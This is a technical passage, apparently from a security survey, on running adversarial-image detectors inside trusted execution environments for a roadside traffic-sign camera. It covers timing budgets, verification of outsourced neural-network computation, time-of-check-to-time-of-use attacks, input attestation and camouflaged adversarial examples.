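In a separate end-to-end test, ASGARD added 2.01% to MobileNetV1's running time. That figure excludes the time to pass the image into the enclave and the result back. ASGARD protects only against malicious software, so someone who opens the camera could still read the camera's memory.

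### GPU TEEs in a data centre

Chrapek and colleagues also tested Llama2 7B on an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode, where throughput fell by 4% to 8%. The loss shrank as they processed more or longer texts at once. Calculations inside the GPU run at nearly full speed, but each command and each transfer between the main processor and the GPU takes longer. As a rough formula,

relative overhead = (n·s + c) / T,

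where *n* is the number of commands that start a calculation on the GPU (kernel launches), *s* the extra time per launch, *c* the extra time for copying data and *T* the running time without protection.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured *s*, the added time per launch, at about 12 microseconds on a B200. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that setup takes roughly 330 microseconds for each copy to a B300. Suppose a small detector uses 50 launches and one copy, and takes 1 millisecond without protection. Protection would add 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93 milliseconds, or 93%. For a large model with the same launches and copy but 100 milliseconds of calculation, the overhead would be 0.93%.

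Asad and Grunseid's experiments show the same pattern. They timed one step of a simulated language model with about 181 launches. Confidential mode raised the time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, an increase of about 20 microseconds per launch, so 12 microseconds is probably too optimistic for real programs. When they recorded the launches in advance and submitted them as a single CUDA graph, the step took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 without it. This technique suits a detector that always performs the same operations.

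Faster hardware can increase the percentage of throughput lost. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10% of its throughput on an RTX Pro 6000 but 26% on the much faster B300, because the calculations took less time while the transfers did not speed up. Data moved to the B300 at 11 GB a second in confidential mode, compared with 55 GB a second without it. Copies also blocked the program that requested them, so it couldn't prepare the next frame until they finished.

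Asad and Grunseid report overheads of 1% to 3% for well-configured language models, and 30% to 40% for standard software without their adjustments. Their paper and Yin and Wang's both come from companies that work in confidential computing, and many of Yin and Wang's figures are from single runs. The low figures therefore need more independent support than the high ones.

For the roadside camera, the absolute delay matters more than the percentage. A one-millisecond detector with 93% overhead still leaves over 31 milliseconds per frame, and sending the frame to the data centre may well take longer than the check. A CPU enclave could also be cheaper for occasional images. In Chrapek and colleagues' tests with small batches, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per unit of output as TDX.

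Some frames can be late even when the average delay is low. Chrapek and colleagues left about 0.64% of their SGX and TDX measurements out of their plots as outliers. If the same share of frames from a 30-frame-per-second camera were late, there would be a late frame about every five seconds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) recommends that future tests report the latency that 95% or 99% of requests stay below, which engineers need to know when a system has to meet a deadline.

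### A budget for the roadside camera

None of these measurements is of a manipulated-image detector running in an enclave, so the camera's time budget has to rest on assumptions. Suppose that preparing the frame, copying it into the enclave and signing the verdict take 4 milliseconds in total, and that one run of a small classifier takes 5 milliseconds on a protected accelerator or 25 milliseconds on a single processor core. The accelerator figure is plausible because MobileNetV1 took less than 6 milliseconds in ASGARD.

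If a detector needs *k* extra runs of the classifier and each run takes *t* milliseconds, the frame fits when

4 + (1 + k)·t ≤ 33.3.

The table applies this to several detectors. It leaves out minor work such as smoothing the image, and it assumes that a MagNet-style autoencoder takes a tenth as long as the classifier. For NIC, it uses 28%, the highest overhead measured on ImageNet.

| What runs on each frame | With a protected accelerator | On one processor core |
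|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9 ms | 29 ms |
| Classifier and small autoencoder | 9.5 ms | 31.5 ms |
| Classifier and NIC | 10.4 ms | **36 ms** |
| Feature squeezing, one squeezer | 14 ms | **54 ms** |
| Feature squeezing, three squeezers | 24 ms | **104 ms** |
| Masking with 36 masks, first round | **184 ms** | **904 ms** |
| Dropout uncertainty, 50 extra runs | **259 ms** | **1,279 ms** |

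The times in bold exceed the budget. On one core, there is no time for an extra run. With the accelerator, there is time for four extra runs, and feature squeezing with three squeezers would fit if each run took at most 7.3 milliseconds. If protection tripled the accelerator's running time, as SecDeep's did in the best case, each run would take 15 milliseconds and even one squeezer would slightly exceed the limit.

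### Checking later, less often or in stages

Passive detection is an obvious response to a slow detector, because a 100-millisecond check then delays the alarm but not the label. However, the system may have acted on three false labels before the alarm is raised.

But passive detection doesn't reduce the amount of work. Feature squeezing with one squeezer takes 54 milliseconds per frame on one core, so the core can process only 18.5 of the 30 frames that arrive each second. After a minute, the detector would be nearly 700 frames behind, and an alarm for a frame arriving then would come 37 seconds late.

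The owner could instead check only some of the frames. On one core, labelling all 30 frames takes 870 milliseconds of every second. The remaining 130 are enough for five extra runs, so the detector could check about one frame in six. If the enclave picks each frame with probability *p*, the chance that it checks at least one of *m* manipulated frames is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

For *p* = 1/6, this is 17% for a single injected frame, 60% for five frames and almost 100% for a false sign held up for ten seconds. Sampling therefore works much better against long-lasting stickers than against brief injections. The frames must be chosen unpredictably, because an attacker who knew the schedule could insert false frames between checks. Sampling also works with gated detection if the warning system accepts labels only from checked frames. It would then get about five labels a second, which should be enough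 for a fixed sign.

A staged detector runs a fast check on every frame and a slow one only on frames that the first check flags. Suppose the accelerator needs 9.5 milliseconds per frame for the classifier and a small autoencoder, and another 180 milliseconds to run masking on a flagged frame. If the first check flags a share *q* of frames, the average time per frame is 9.5 + 180·*q* milliseconds. That average is 18.5 milliseconds when *q* is 5%, and it stays within the budget as long as *q* is below 13%.

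The average is reassuring only if the flagged frames are spread out. Five more frames arrive during each masking check, so ten seconds of glare that triggers the first stage on every frame would create 57 seconds of work. An attacker could deliberately cause the same backlog with images that only need to trigger the first stage. The owner has to decide in advance whether to release or withhold unchecked labels during a backlog. Releasing them gives the attacker a way past the detector, while withholding them stops the warning system, though someone will notice that it has stopped.

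Staging also limits detection, because an attack that evades the first stage never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 90% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. False alarms fall much more. If the first stage wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs and the second wrongly flags 4% of those, the pair wrongly flags 0.2%. The first check, which takes less computation, is often easier to fool. It also has to respond to the same attacks as the second. An autoencoder that detects faint perturbations but misses stickers would make the masking stage useless against stickers.

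### When the normal world controls the schedule

All these times assume that the detector gets the processor when it needs it. In most TEEs, software outside the enclave decides when the detector runs. Malware in the operating system could halve the detector's processor time, so that a 30-millisecond check takes 60 milliseconds. It could do this without reading or changing anything in the enclave, and the attestation and signatures would remain valid.

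A protected accelerator doesn't prevent an attacker from delaying results. In ASGARD, the normal operating system receives the NPU's interrupts and controls its clock. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could slow the clock, or suppress the interrupts and leave the enclave waiting for a result. SecDeep and StrongBox exclude denial of service from the attacks they address.

| Design | What decides when the detector runs | Guarantee of timely execution |
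|---|---|---|
| SGX | Operating system | None |
| TDX and SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | None |
| OP-TEE application on TrustZone | Linux in the normal world | None by default |
| TrustZone with a timer reserved for the secure world | Secure firmware | Regular access to the processor, but no guarantee that a check finishes on time |
| ASGARD | Normal operating system | None |

The reserved timer relies on TrustZone's interrupt controller, which can assign some interrupts to the secure world, as Wang, Deng and colleagues describe. Firmware could use a secure timer to give the secure world the processor at regular intervals, even if Linux never calls the detector. The detector would still need a fresh frame, enough memory bandwidth and a processor clock that the normal world can't slow down. OP-TEE applications don't normally start this way, so the engineer would also have to add scheduling code to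 the most trusted part of the device.

Another option is to reserve a whole processor core for the enclave. Moon and colleagues describe an earlier system, LEAP, that does this, but they say it uses a small device's resources less flexibly. Kiri and colleagues turn off interrupts on a microcontroller, which prevents other software from pausing a check but doesn't by itself make the check start on time.

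Since the enclave usually can't enforce a deadline, the recipient has to. With gated detection, the warning system can start its own clock when it requests a verdict and reject any that arrives too late. With passive detection, the enclave can send signed, numbered reports of how many frames it has checked, and the owner can investigate if the count falls behind. With a 33-millisecond limit, the warning system would reject genuine verdicts whenever the device was briefly busy. A 200-millisecond limit would allow for most such delays, but a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.8 metres in that time.

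## Can a detector in an enclave rely on computation done outside it?

A large classifier may not fit in an enclave, or may run too slowly there. An engineer can leave the classifier in the normal world and protect only the detector, but the detector then depends on values computed in the normal world, where malware can change them.

Suppose malware on the roadside camera is designed to pass off a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. If the detector reads activations, the malware can record those of a genuine speed-limit sign and send them with the false label. The Mahalanobis method or NIC would then detect nothing unusual. Feature squeezing is even easier to defeat, because the malware can return the same list of probabilities for the original frame and the squeezed copy, which gives a distance of 0. Either way, the enclave runs the approved code and signs a verdict of "clean", and the malware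 doesn't need an adversarial example.

Cloud customers have a similar problem, because a provider could save money by running a simpler, less accurate model, or could alter the results. *SafetyNets* (2017) proposed that the server send a mathematical proof of its calculation. This requires no TEE, but such proofs are slow. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) reports that the largest network tested with SafetyNets handled about 13 inputs a second with these proofs and over 3,500 in an SGX enclave.

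### Where to put the model and the detector

| Placement | What malware outside the enclave can forge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model and detector inside | The frame, unless the enclave reads the sensor directly | Needs the most protected memory and computing power |
| Detector inside, model outside | Activations and outputs | The detector can't trust what it reads |
| Detector inside, model outside, with every layer verified | The frame, as above | The enclave has to receive and check a lot of data |
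| Small second model inside, large model outside | The large model's answer, if the forgery resembles the small model's answer | Honest disagreements cause false alarms |
| One model split across the boundary | The features that enter the enclave | Usually protects the weights, not the result |

Running the whole computation inside the enclave is the safest choice but can be slow. Tramèr and Boneh's SGX enclave processed 16 images a second with MobileNet, compared with 900 on an unprotected graphics card. Saini and colleagues note that newer hardware, such as GPU TEEs, can run entire large models under protection. However, a cheap roadside camera is unlikely to have such hardware.

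Designers of split models have mostly tried to prevent model theft. In *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the main network runs in the normal world, and a much thinner branch in the secure world reads its features and corrects its answer. Someone who steals only the main network gets a model that is up to 18.6 percentage points less accurate. However, the threat model doesn't cover forged features. If the secure world adds the two networks' scores for each label, malware in the normal world could decide the result by sending an enormous score for one label, such as "speed limit".

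Pelta also splits a model, but does so to hide gradients. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) does list integrity as a goal, but its inference algorithm recombines the graphics card's results in the enclave without checking them.

### Checking the matrix products

Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and checking a product can take far less work than computing it. Tramèr and Boneh's system, Slalom, sends the multiplications to an unprotected graphics card and checks the results in the enclave, using a test that Freivalds published in 1977.

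Suppose the graphics card returns a matrix *C* that should equal *AB*. The enclave picks a random vector *r* and checks whether *Cr* equals *A*(*Br*). Multiplying *B* by *r* first means that the enclave never has to multiply two matrices. In this example, a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], AB = [19 22; 43 50].

Malware changes the 50 to 51, and the enclave picks *r* = (2, 3). It computes

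Br = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38)

A(Br) = (1·28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236)

Cr = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 51·3) = (104, 239).

The second values differ, so the enclave rejects the result. A correct product always passes.

A wrong product can pass by luck. If the malware had changed the second row to (46, 48), its errors of +3 and −2 would have cancelled, because 3·2 − 2·3 = 0. Malware that knew *r* could choose such errors deliberately, so the enclave must keep *r* secret. For any wrong entry in *C*, once the other values in *r* are fixed, at most one choice of the value that multiplies that entry makes the errors in its row cancel. If the enclave picks each value at random from a set *S* of numbers, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|. Repeating the test *k* times with new vectors reduces this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ.

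For *n* × *n* matrices, the test takes 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. In the example above, the test takes 12 multiplications and computing the product takes only 8. With *n* = 1,000, the test takes 3 million and computing the product takes 1 billion. The measured savings were smaller. For matrices up to 2,048 wide, checking the product in SGX was 4 to 8 times as fast as computing it.

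Slalom picks its random values from about a million integers and runs the test twice per layer. For a 50-layer network, the chance that it accepts a wrong result is less than 1 in 22 billion. If malware tampered with every frame from the roadside camera, the enclave would accept about one tampered frame in 23 years and reject the rest.

The enclave can do part of the test in advance because the weights don't change. For a layer that turns an input *x* into *y* = *xW*, it picks a secret vector *s*, computes *Ws* once and stores both. For each frame, it then only has to check that

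y·s = x·(Ws),

which takes one multiplication per input and output value. The enclave no longer needs the weights themselves, so the memory for the VGG16 network falls from 550 MB to 36 MB. It can keep using the same *s*, but an attacker who learned *s* through a side channel could choose errors that cancel.

The test needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom rounds all values to integers, which reduced accuracy on ImageNet by at most 0.5 percentage points. The enclave itself computes the non-linear steps, which account for only about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16.

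Slalom ran VGG16 up to 20.3 times as fast as the enclave alone, but the standard MobileNet only 3.6 times as fast, because MobileNet does less calculation per value. The 3.6-fold speedup would still raise MobileNet from 16 to about 58 images a second, enough for the roadside camera. However, the enclave has to read the output of every linear layer. For MobileNet, that is 5 million values per frame, or 20 MB at four bytes each, which adds up to 600 MB a second for the camera.

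Slalom should work well with a detector, although Tramèr and Boneh didn't combine the two. The enclave ends up with verified activations from every layer, which LID, NIC and the Mahalanobis method need. The enclave could probably also check the gradient for the Mahalanobis method, since computing it involves similar matrix products. But verification doesn't make the classifier harder to fool, because the weights are on the unprotected graphics card, where malware can read them and use them to compute adversarial examples.

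### Newer and cheaper checks

*SLIP-SEC* (2025) uses the same kind of precomputed test for a split model. The test's total chance of error over *L* layers is at most L/|F|ᵏ, where |F| is the number of possible random values.

Exact arithmetic is harder in language models because their attention layers compute exponentials, which are not whole numbers, and then multiply them further. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) therefore uses a version of Freivalds' test that works on decimal numbers. With 1,000 earlier tokens and 128 values per token, checking one product takes roughly 1,100 operations, compared with 128,000 to recompute it. Such a test has to tolerate rounding errors, so it may also miss tampering of about the same size. An engineer should check whether changes that small could change whether the detector flags an input.

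Soter and TSQP check a graphics card's work by sending it extra calculations whose answers the enclave already knows, but Saini and colleagues defeated these checks by exploiting the reuse of precomputed secrets. Published speeds may exclude the time spent on verification. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) says that trusted hardware must not accept certain matrices "on the host's word", but the optional Freivalds test was turned off in all the paper's measurements.

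### Fides: a small model checks a large one

An enclave can run a smaller model on the same image so that the two models' answers can be compared, which avoids verifying the calculation itself. *A Generative Framework for Low-Cost Result Validation* (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with Fides, which is designed for clients that send images to a server they don't trust. A large "service model" runs outside the server's SGX enclave and a smaller "verification model" runs inside it. The client receives both answers and uses a small neural network to decide whether someone has tampered with the service model's answer. The detector therefore runs on the client's device and relies on the enclave to protect the verification model.

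The verification model is a pre-trained network that learns to imitate the service model. Training starts with only the last layer and adds earlier layers until the verification model's accuracy is close enough to the service model's. Kumar and colleagues then store each of the verification model's weights in one byte. They used ResNet-50 to check ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 to check DenseNet-201, and EfficientNet-B0 to check EfficientNet-B7.

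To see how tampering affects the answers, they measured the Jeffreys divergence between the two lists of probabilities, *P* and *Q*:

J(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ (P(i) − Q(i)) log(P(i)/Q(i)).

The camera has three labels: stop, speed limit and give way. If the verification model's answer is (0.81, 0.14, 0.05) and the service model's is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the divergence is 0.03. If malware replaces the service model's answer with (0.05, 0.92, 0.03), the divergence rises to 1.80. A careful attacker can reduce it by averaging the service model's two highest probabilities and giving the wrong label a tiny lead. The answer (0.485, 0.485, 0.03), with "speed limit" just ahead, has a divergence of only 0.30.

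A fixed threshold on divergence doesn't work well because models sometimes disagree even without tampering. With ResNet on ImageNet, tampering raised the average divergence from 0.035 to 3.96 when the models had agreed beforehand. When they had already disagreed, tampering lowered the average from 1.30 to 1.07, and the ranges with and without tampering overlapped heavily.

Kumar and colleagues trained the client's detection network against an attacker network. The attacker network learns to produce wrong answers that look like ordinary errors, and the detection network learns to recognise them. This avoids training on a fixed list of known attacks. A third network predicts which of the two models was right, if either, so that the client can recover the correct label. Its predictions were correct for 80% of detected attacks on average.

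The tests covered four kinds of attack. A naive attacker replaces the service model's answer without trying to avoid detection, while an advanced attacker uses tricks such as the averaging above. The others altered images with FGSM or PGD, or built a backdoor into the service model, which makes it err whenever an image contains a certain pattern. The table gives the range of detection accuracy across the three pairs of networks:

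| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive change to the answer | 95–97% | 90–93% | 82–84% |
| Advanced change to the answer | 95–98% | 82–90% | 76–79% |
| FGSM or PGD | 89–96% | 93–96% | 85–88% |
| Backdoor | 95–98% | 97% | 88–89% |

These accuracies count both missed attacks and false alarms as errors. For the advanced attack on ImageNet, the paper also gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. If half the test answers were genuine, the accuracy and F1 scores together imply a false positive rate of about 20% to 25%. At 30 frames per second, that would mean six or seven false alarms per second.

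Fides adds little work for the client, whose detection network took less than 0.26 milliseconds to run. In the slowest case, the verification model took 130 milliseconds longer in the enclave than the service model did on a graphics card, enough time for the camera to produce about four frames.

Kumar and colleagues also report that Fides was 1.7 to 25.7 times as fast as running the service model in the enclave, and 4.8 to 26.4 times as fast as checking it with Freivalds' test. So for at least one network, their version of Freivalds' test must have been slower than running the whole model in the enclave. Tramèr and Boneh found the opposite with Slalom. Kumar and colleagues say part of the gap arose because they ran the checks one after another. However, they also left out the time for entering and leaving the enclave, and including it would have made Slalom slower. Their comparison is therefore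 weak evidence of how fast a well-optimised Slalom would be. Fides also gives a weaker guarantee, since it often misses wrong calculations, whereas Slalom almost never accepts one.

### Which copy of the image does each model see?

In Fides, the client checks the enclave's attestation and then sends the image to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave passes a copy to the service model. Malware on the server can change that copy but not the one in the enclave.

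| Attack | Image in the service model | Image in the enclave | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware changes the service model's answer | Original | Original | The answers differ |
| Malware adds a perturbation on the server | Altered | Original | The answers differ |
| Someone puts stickers on the sign | Altered | Altered | Both models may give the same wrong label |

Kumar and colleagues don't say whether the verification model received the original or the altered image in the FGSM and PGD tests. It was probably the original, because their threat model places all attacks on the server. If so, the 85% to 88% result on ImageNet measures how well Fides detects tampering on the server, but not how well it detects images altered before the client sent them.

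A perturbation that fools both models in the same way would probably pass, because their answers would agree. Training one model to imitate the other reduces disagreements on unmanipulated inputs, but it may also make this failure more likely, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. SID, the wavelet detector, deliberately uses a second network that should make different mistakes. An attacker can also target both models at once by using the known service model and building a copy of the verification model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, also a second network, missed nearly all such joint attacks until it was trained against them.

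### A robot that checks its own movements

An enclave can check outside software more reliably if it can compare that software with direct measurements. *Janus*, by Longari, Jannone and colleagues, applies this idea to industrial robots. The software that drives the motors runs in a microcontroller's normal world, where it is easy to update. In the secure world, a mathematical model of the robot predicts how the arm should move for a given motor torque. A large gap between prediction and measurement suggests that an attacker has changed the control software.

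The secure world calculates the torque from position and electric-current sensors that only it can read, because malware could forge a torque value reported by the control software. If the control software needs the readings, the secure world passes them on. Malware can then misuse them but can't change the detector's input.

The detector computes a residual *r*, which follows any unexplained torque τ according to

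dr/dt = K(τ − r),

where *K* determines how quickly it responds. If τ is constant and *K* is 10 per second, *r* reaches 63% of τ after 0.1 seconds and 95% after 0.3 seconds. When *r* passes a threshold, the secure world stops the motors.

A secure timer starts each check, so the control software can't skip it. On a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q microcontroller board, a check took 1.408 milliseconds, including 0.012 milliseconds to switch between the secure and non-secure worlds.

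Longari and colleagues tested detection on a simulated arm with two joints. When an attack suddenly shifted the position signal used by the control software, the detector flagged it within 0.07 seconds. Two attacks that gradually increased the position error went undetected in 14 of 24 tests, and in one the arm strayed 280.8 millimetres from its path. The residual depends on how fast the error grows, so a slow drift can stay below the threshold. The detector raised no false alarms, but Longari and colleagues had chosen the thresholds to avoid them on the same movements.

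Janus trusts its sensors and the planned path, so it can't detect an attacker who changes the robot's task. A detector for camera images has no equivalent physical model, because no equation predicts which sign should appear in front of the lens.

### Activations altered on the way to a server

A small device can also run the first layers of a network and send the activations to a server, which runs the rest. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies an attacker who intercepts these activations and replaces them with realistic false ones. The attacker needs no access to the original image or the classifier's weights.

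Their detector uses a type of autoencoder trained on ordinary activations. It checks the reconstruction error and how far the autoencoder's internal summary has moved from its normal range. These measures worked well over a clean connection, with a false positive rate of 0.4% in one version, but simulated radio interference raised that rate to 30%. The classifier was much less sensitive, losing only 0.57 percentage points of accuracy even under "severe" noise.

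Interference damages a few values badly and leaves most intact, so Yousefi and Debroy added measures based on the median. If the errors for five values are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 9, the mean is 1.9 but the median is still 0.1. An attack that changes many values should raise the median too.

The results depended heavily on where they split the network. These are the figures for VGG19 with severe noise and a strong attack:

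| Last layer on the device | Detector's AUC | Detection time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100% | 46.8 ms |
| 16 | 100% | 13.3 ms |
| 18 | 99.4% | 13.2 ms |
| 20 | 55.5% | 13.1 ms |

At layer 20, the detector did little better than guessing. Yousefi and Debroy explain that false activations from deeper layers look more like ordinary ones. Layer 12 produces more data, so checking its output takes longer than the 33 milliseconds between camera frames. Splitting at layer 16 or 18 would avoid both problems for this network, but the best layer varied between networks. The times are from a server with a graphics card and no TEE. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector.

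A cryptographic authentication code is a more reliable defence against tampering on the network. If an enclave on the camera attaches one to the activations, the server can detect any change, however realistic the new values look. Interference would also invalidate the code, so the connection has to correct errors or resend damaged data before the server checks it. The code doesn't help if malware on the camera alters the activations before the enclave authenticates them. To guard against that, the enclave has to compute the first layers itself or verify them as Slalom does.

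## Can the input be changed before or after it is checked?

A detector's result applies only to the bytes it examined. If malware replaces a frame before the detector reads it, the detector scores a fabricated picture; if malware does so afterwards, the model labels an unchecked one. In both cases, the detector works correctly and the enclave's signature is valid.

### One frame's path through the camera

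Suppose malware controls the roadside camera's operating system, and only the detector runs in an enclave. The malware can interfere at almost every stage between the lens and the label:

| Stage | What normally happens | What the malware can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Turns light into pixel values | Change the exposure or stop the sensor, but not choose the picture |
| Driver | Fetches the frame from the sensor | Supply a different frame, such as one from the day before |
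| Shared memory | Holds the frame where the enclave can read it | Overwrite the frame at any moment, even while the detector is reading it |
| Detector | Scores the frame inside the enclave | Nothing, if the detector works on a copy in the enclave's own memory |
| Preprocessing | Crops, scales or compresses the frame for the model | Alter the result |
| Model | Labels the frame | Give the model another frame, or change the label |

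Moving the preprocessing and the model into the enclave closes the last two gaps, but the enclave still has to receive the frame through shared memory from an untrusted driver.

### Time of check and time of use

A program has a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw if somebody can change data after the program checks it but before the program uses it. One common cause is a double fetch, in which privileged code reads the same shared memory twice. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (Schwarz, Gruss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an operating system that measures the length of a string and then copies it. An attacker who lengthens the string after the measurement makes the system write past the end of its buffer.

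The same can happen with an image. Suppose each frame in shared memory has a header with its width and height. The enclave reads the header, confirms that the frame is 224 by 224 pixels, and sets aside 151 KB. It then reads the header again to calculate how much to copy. If malware has changed the size to 1920 by 1080 between the two reads, the enclave writes 6.2 MB into a 151 KB space and overwrites its own data.

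Malware can also defeat the detector without causing an overflow if the detector and the model both read the frame from shared memory. It can leave a clean frame there for the detector, then swap in a perturbed one before the model reads it. A detector may need several milliseconds to score a frame, while overwriting the 151 KB frame takes a small fraction of a millisecond.

The malware can time the swap by measuring how quickly it can access the memory. Memory that another program has just read is faster to access because the processor keeps a copy in its cache. Schwarz and colleagues used this difference to detect the first read and change the value before the second, with a success rate of up to 97%. They also warn that a compiler can turn one read in the source code into two, so a programmer who inspects only the source may miss the flaw.

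The usual remedy is to copy the frame once and never return to shared memory:

1. The enclave copies the header and pixels into its own memory, with a fixed limit on the size.
2. It checks the header in the copy.
3. It does any cropping and scaling itself, and gives the resulting bytes to both the detector and the model.
4. It hashes those bytes and signs the hash together with the verdict and the label.

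If the model runs in another protected environment, such as a GPU TEE, that environment can check the hash to confirm that it received the bytes the detector cleared. The hash doesn't help if the model runs in the normal world, where malware can skip the check, just as it can forge activations.

Copying a full-HD frame takes about 1.2 milliseconds at 5 GB a second, but the copy would use 6.2 MB of the 14 MB available to applications on the HiKey960 board. The enclave could use less memory by copying and scaling a few rows at a time, as long as it reads each row only once.

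Schwarz and colleagues propose a different remedy that uses Intel's transactional memory. The processor tracks the data a program has read and restarts the operation if another program changes any of it. This slowed protected system calls by only 0.8%. However, the processor can track only as much data as fits in its cache, so making a single copy is probably better for images.

### Attesting the inputs as well as the code

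Ordinary remote attestation covers the code loaded at launch but not the data that arrives later. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) extends it to every input with a method called External-Input Attestation.

In their version for AMD's SEV-SNP, a small trusted program runs at a higher privilege level than the application in the enclave, and every input passes through it. The program copies the input into memory that the host can't access, hashes the copy, and only then hands it to the application. It also adds each hash to a chain:

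Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, H(xᵢ)),

where *H* is the hash function, xᵢ is the *i*-th input and Mᵢ is the value of the chain after that input. If the host changes, drops or reorders an input, this value and all later ones change too. The user who sent the inputs computes the same chain and compares the result with the one that comes back with the answer.

The trusted program also sets a freshness flag after hashing an input. The application runs only if the flag is set, and clears the flag after reading the input. The host therefore can't restart the application on an old input without creating a new entry in the chain.

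Hashing the input before the application decodes it matters because an image can exploit a bug in the application during decoding. If that happens, the image's hash is already in the chain and the compromised application lacks the privilege to remove it, so the user will see a mismatch.

External-Input Attestation increased the running time of LeNet-5, a small classifier, by at most 18.30%, and by about 1% when the classifier processed 128 images at once. For the larger AlexNet, the increase was between 0.53% and 2.58%.

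These percentages would probably be much higher for a camera. The classifiers were built for handwritten digits, and each 784-byte image fits in one 4 KB page of memory, which took 1.51 milliseconds to hash. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels fills 37 pages, so hashing it would take 56 milliseconds, longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. A full-HD frame would take 2.3 seconds. However, the measured speed is only 2.7 MB a second, while ordinary server processors can hash hundreds. Huang and colleagues identify hashing as the main bottleneck and suggest speeding it up with special processor instructions or several threads.

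The more basic restriction is that the verifier must already know the inputs. The method works for a hospital that sends its own scans to a rented server and wants to check that the server's owner hasn't swapped them. But the owner of a roadside camera doesn't know what each frame should contain, and so has nothing to compare the chain with. The method also can't expose a sender who submits a manipulated photograph.

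### Images that become harmful after the check

Even without malware, the detector and the model may receive different versions of an image. Most classifiers accept only one image size, so software scales larger images down first. Cameras and websites also often compress images as JPEG files. If the detector checks the original and the model receives the processed version, an attacker can design an image that becomes harmful only after processing.

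Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, call such images camouflaged adversarial examples. Their attack adds two patterns to an image. One varies slowly across the image and would mislead the classifier on its own. The other is fine detail that cancels this effect. Scaling and JPEG compression remove much of the fine detail, so the first pattern then misleads the classifier.

Here is a simplified example with four neighbouring pixels, each with a brightness of 100. The misleading pattern adds 4 to every pixel, and the camouflage alternately adds and subtracts 6:

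| Version | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| With the misleading pattern only | 104, 104, 104, 104 |
| With both patterns, as the detector sees it | 110, 98, 110, 98 |
| After scaling to half the width, as the model sees it | 104, 104 |

Scaling averages each pair of pixels, so the alternating pattern disappears and the shift of 4 remains.

Zou and colleagues create the misleading pattern by training a network to fool a classifier they can inspect, using many scaling and compression settings. They then adjust the fine detail for each picture until the classifier's activations resemble those for the original. The attacker doesn't need to know the target model, the detector or the exact preprocessing. The perturbation limit in the tests was 16/255, twice the 8/255 that many evaluations use.

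In these tests on ImageNet, 89.2% of the camouflaged images got past a detector, about four times the rate for ordinary attacks. After scaling and compression, up to 96.3% of the images fooled classifiers trained to resist attacks. The camouflage was less reliable against a simple check of the label. Before preprocessing, ordinary classifiers that hadn't been used to build the attack labeled about 63% of the images correctly, and robust ones labeled about 84% correctly.

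An older kind of scaling attack hides a completely different picture inside an image, so a stop sign might turn into a speed-limit sign when software shrinks the file. Anyone who looks at the smaller version will notice this, and existing tools detect it from traces in the full-size image. Camouflaged examples look normal at both sizes, and they got past these tools.

The defence is to run the detector on the exact pixels the model receives, after all scaling and compression. A camouflaged image is then an ordinary adversarial example. Zou and colleagues likewise note that an attacker who does the preprocessing in advance loses the benefit of the camouflage. Since the detector they tested caught most ordinary attacks, moving it after the preprocessing should restore much of its detection rate, although an adaptive attack could still defeat it.

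For the roadside camera, this means the enclave should scale the frame before checking it. If the camera compresses its video and sends it to a data centre, the detector should run in the data centre, after decompression. Some checks still need the full-size frame, such as one that looks for the fine pixel grid of a screen held up to the lens. The enclave could run such a check in addition to the check on the scaled frame, but not instead of it.

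### Trusted paths from the sensor

Copying the frame once doesn't help if the driver has already replaced it. TrustZone hardware can reserve a camera for the secure world by assigning the camera's registers, interrupts and memory to it. Malware in the normal world then can't read or replace the frames. But the secure world needs its own camera driver, and camera drivers are large.

*Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (Guo and Lin, 2022) reports that OP-TEE still couldn't use cameras after almost a decade of development. Guo and Lin estimate that moving the Raspberry Pi's camera driver into OP-TEE would require at least 11,000 lines of Linux code, plus 5,000 lines to imitate the parts of Linux that drivers depend on. The work would take many months, and a bug in any of this code could compromise the secure world.

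They instead record an ordinary driver as it runs. A developer takes pictures with the full Linux driver on a trusted machine, while a tool logs every exchange between the driver and the camera. The tool turns the log into a template in which some values, such as the resolution, can vary. In the secure world, a program of about 1,000 lines replays the template to take new pictures, and resets the camera if it responds unexpectedly. Each device took one to three days of work.

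The drawback is that this driver is slow. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 2.1 frames a second, but the evaluation gives 2.1 to 3.6 seconds per frame, depending on resolution. Even 2.1 frames a second is 14 times too slow for the roadside camera, which runs at 30 frames a second. The driver could therefore supply frames only for occasional checks.

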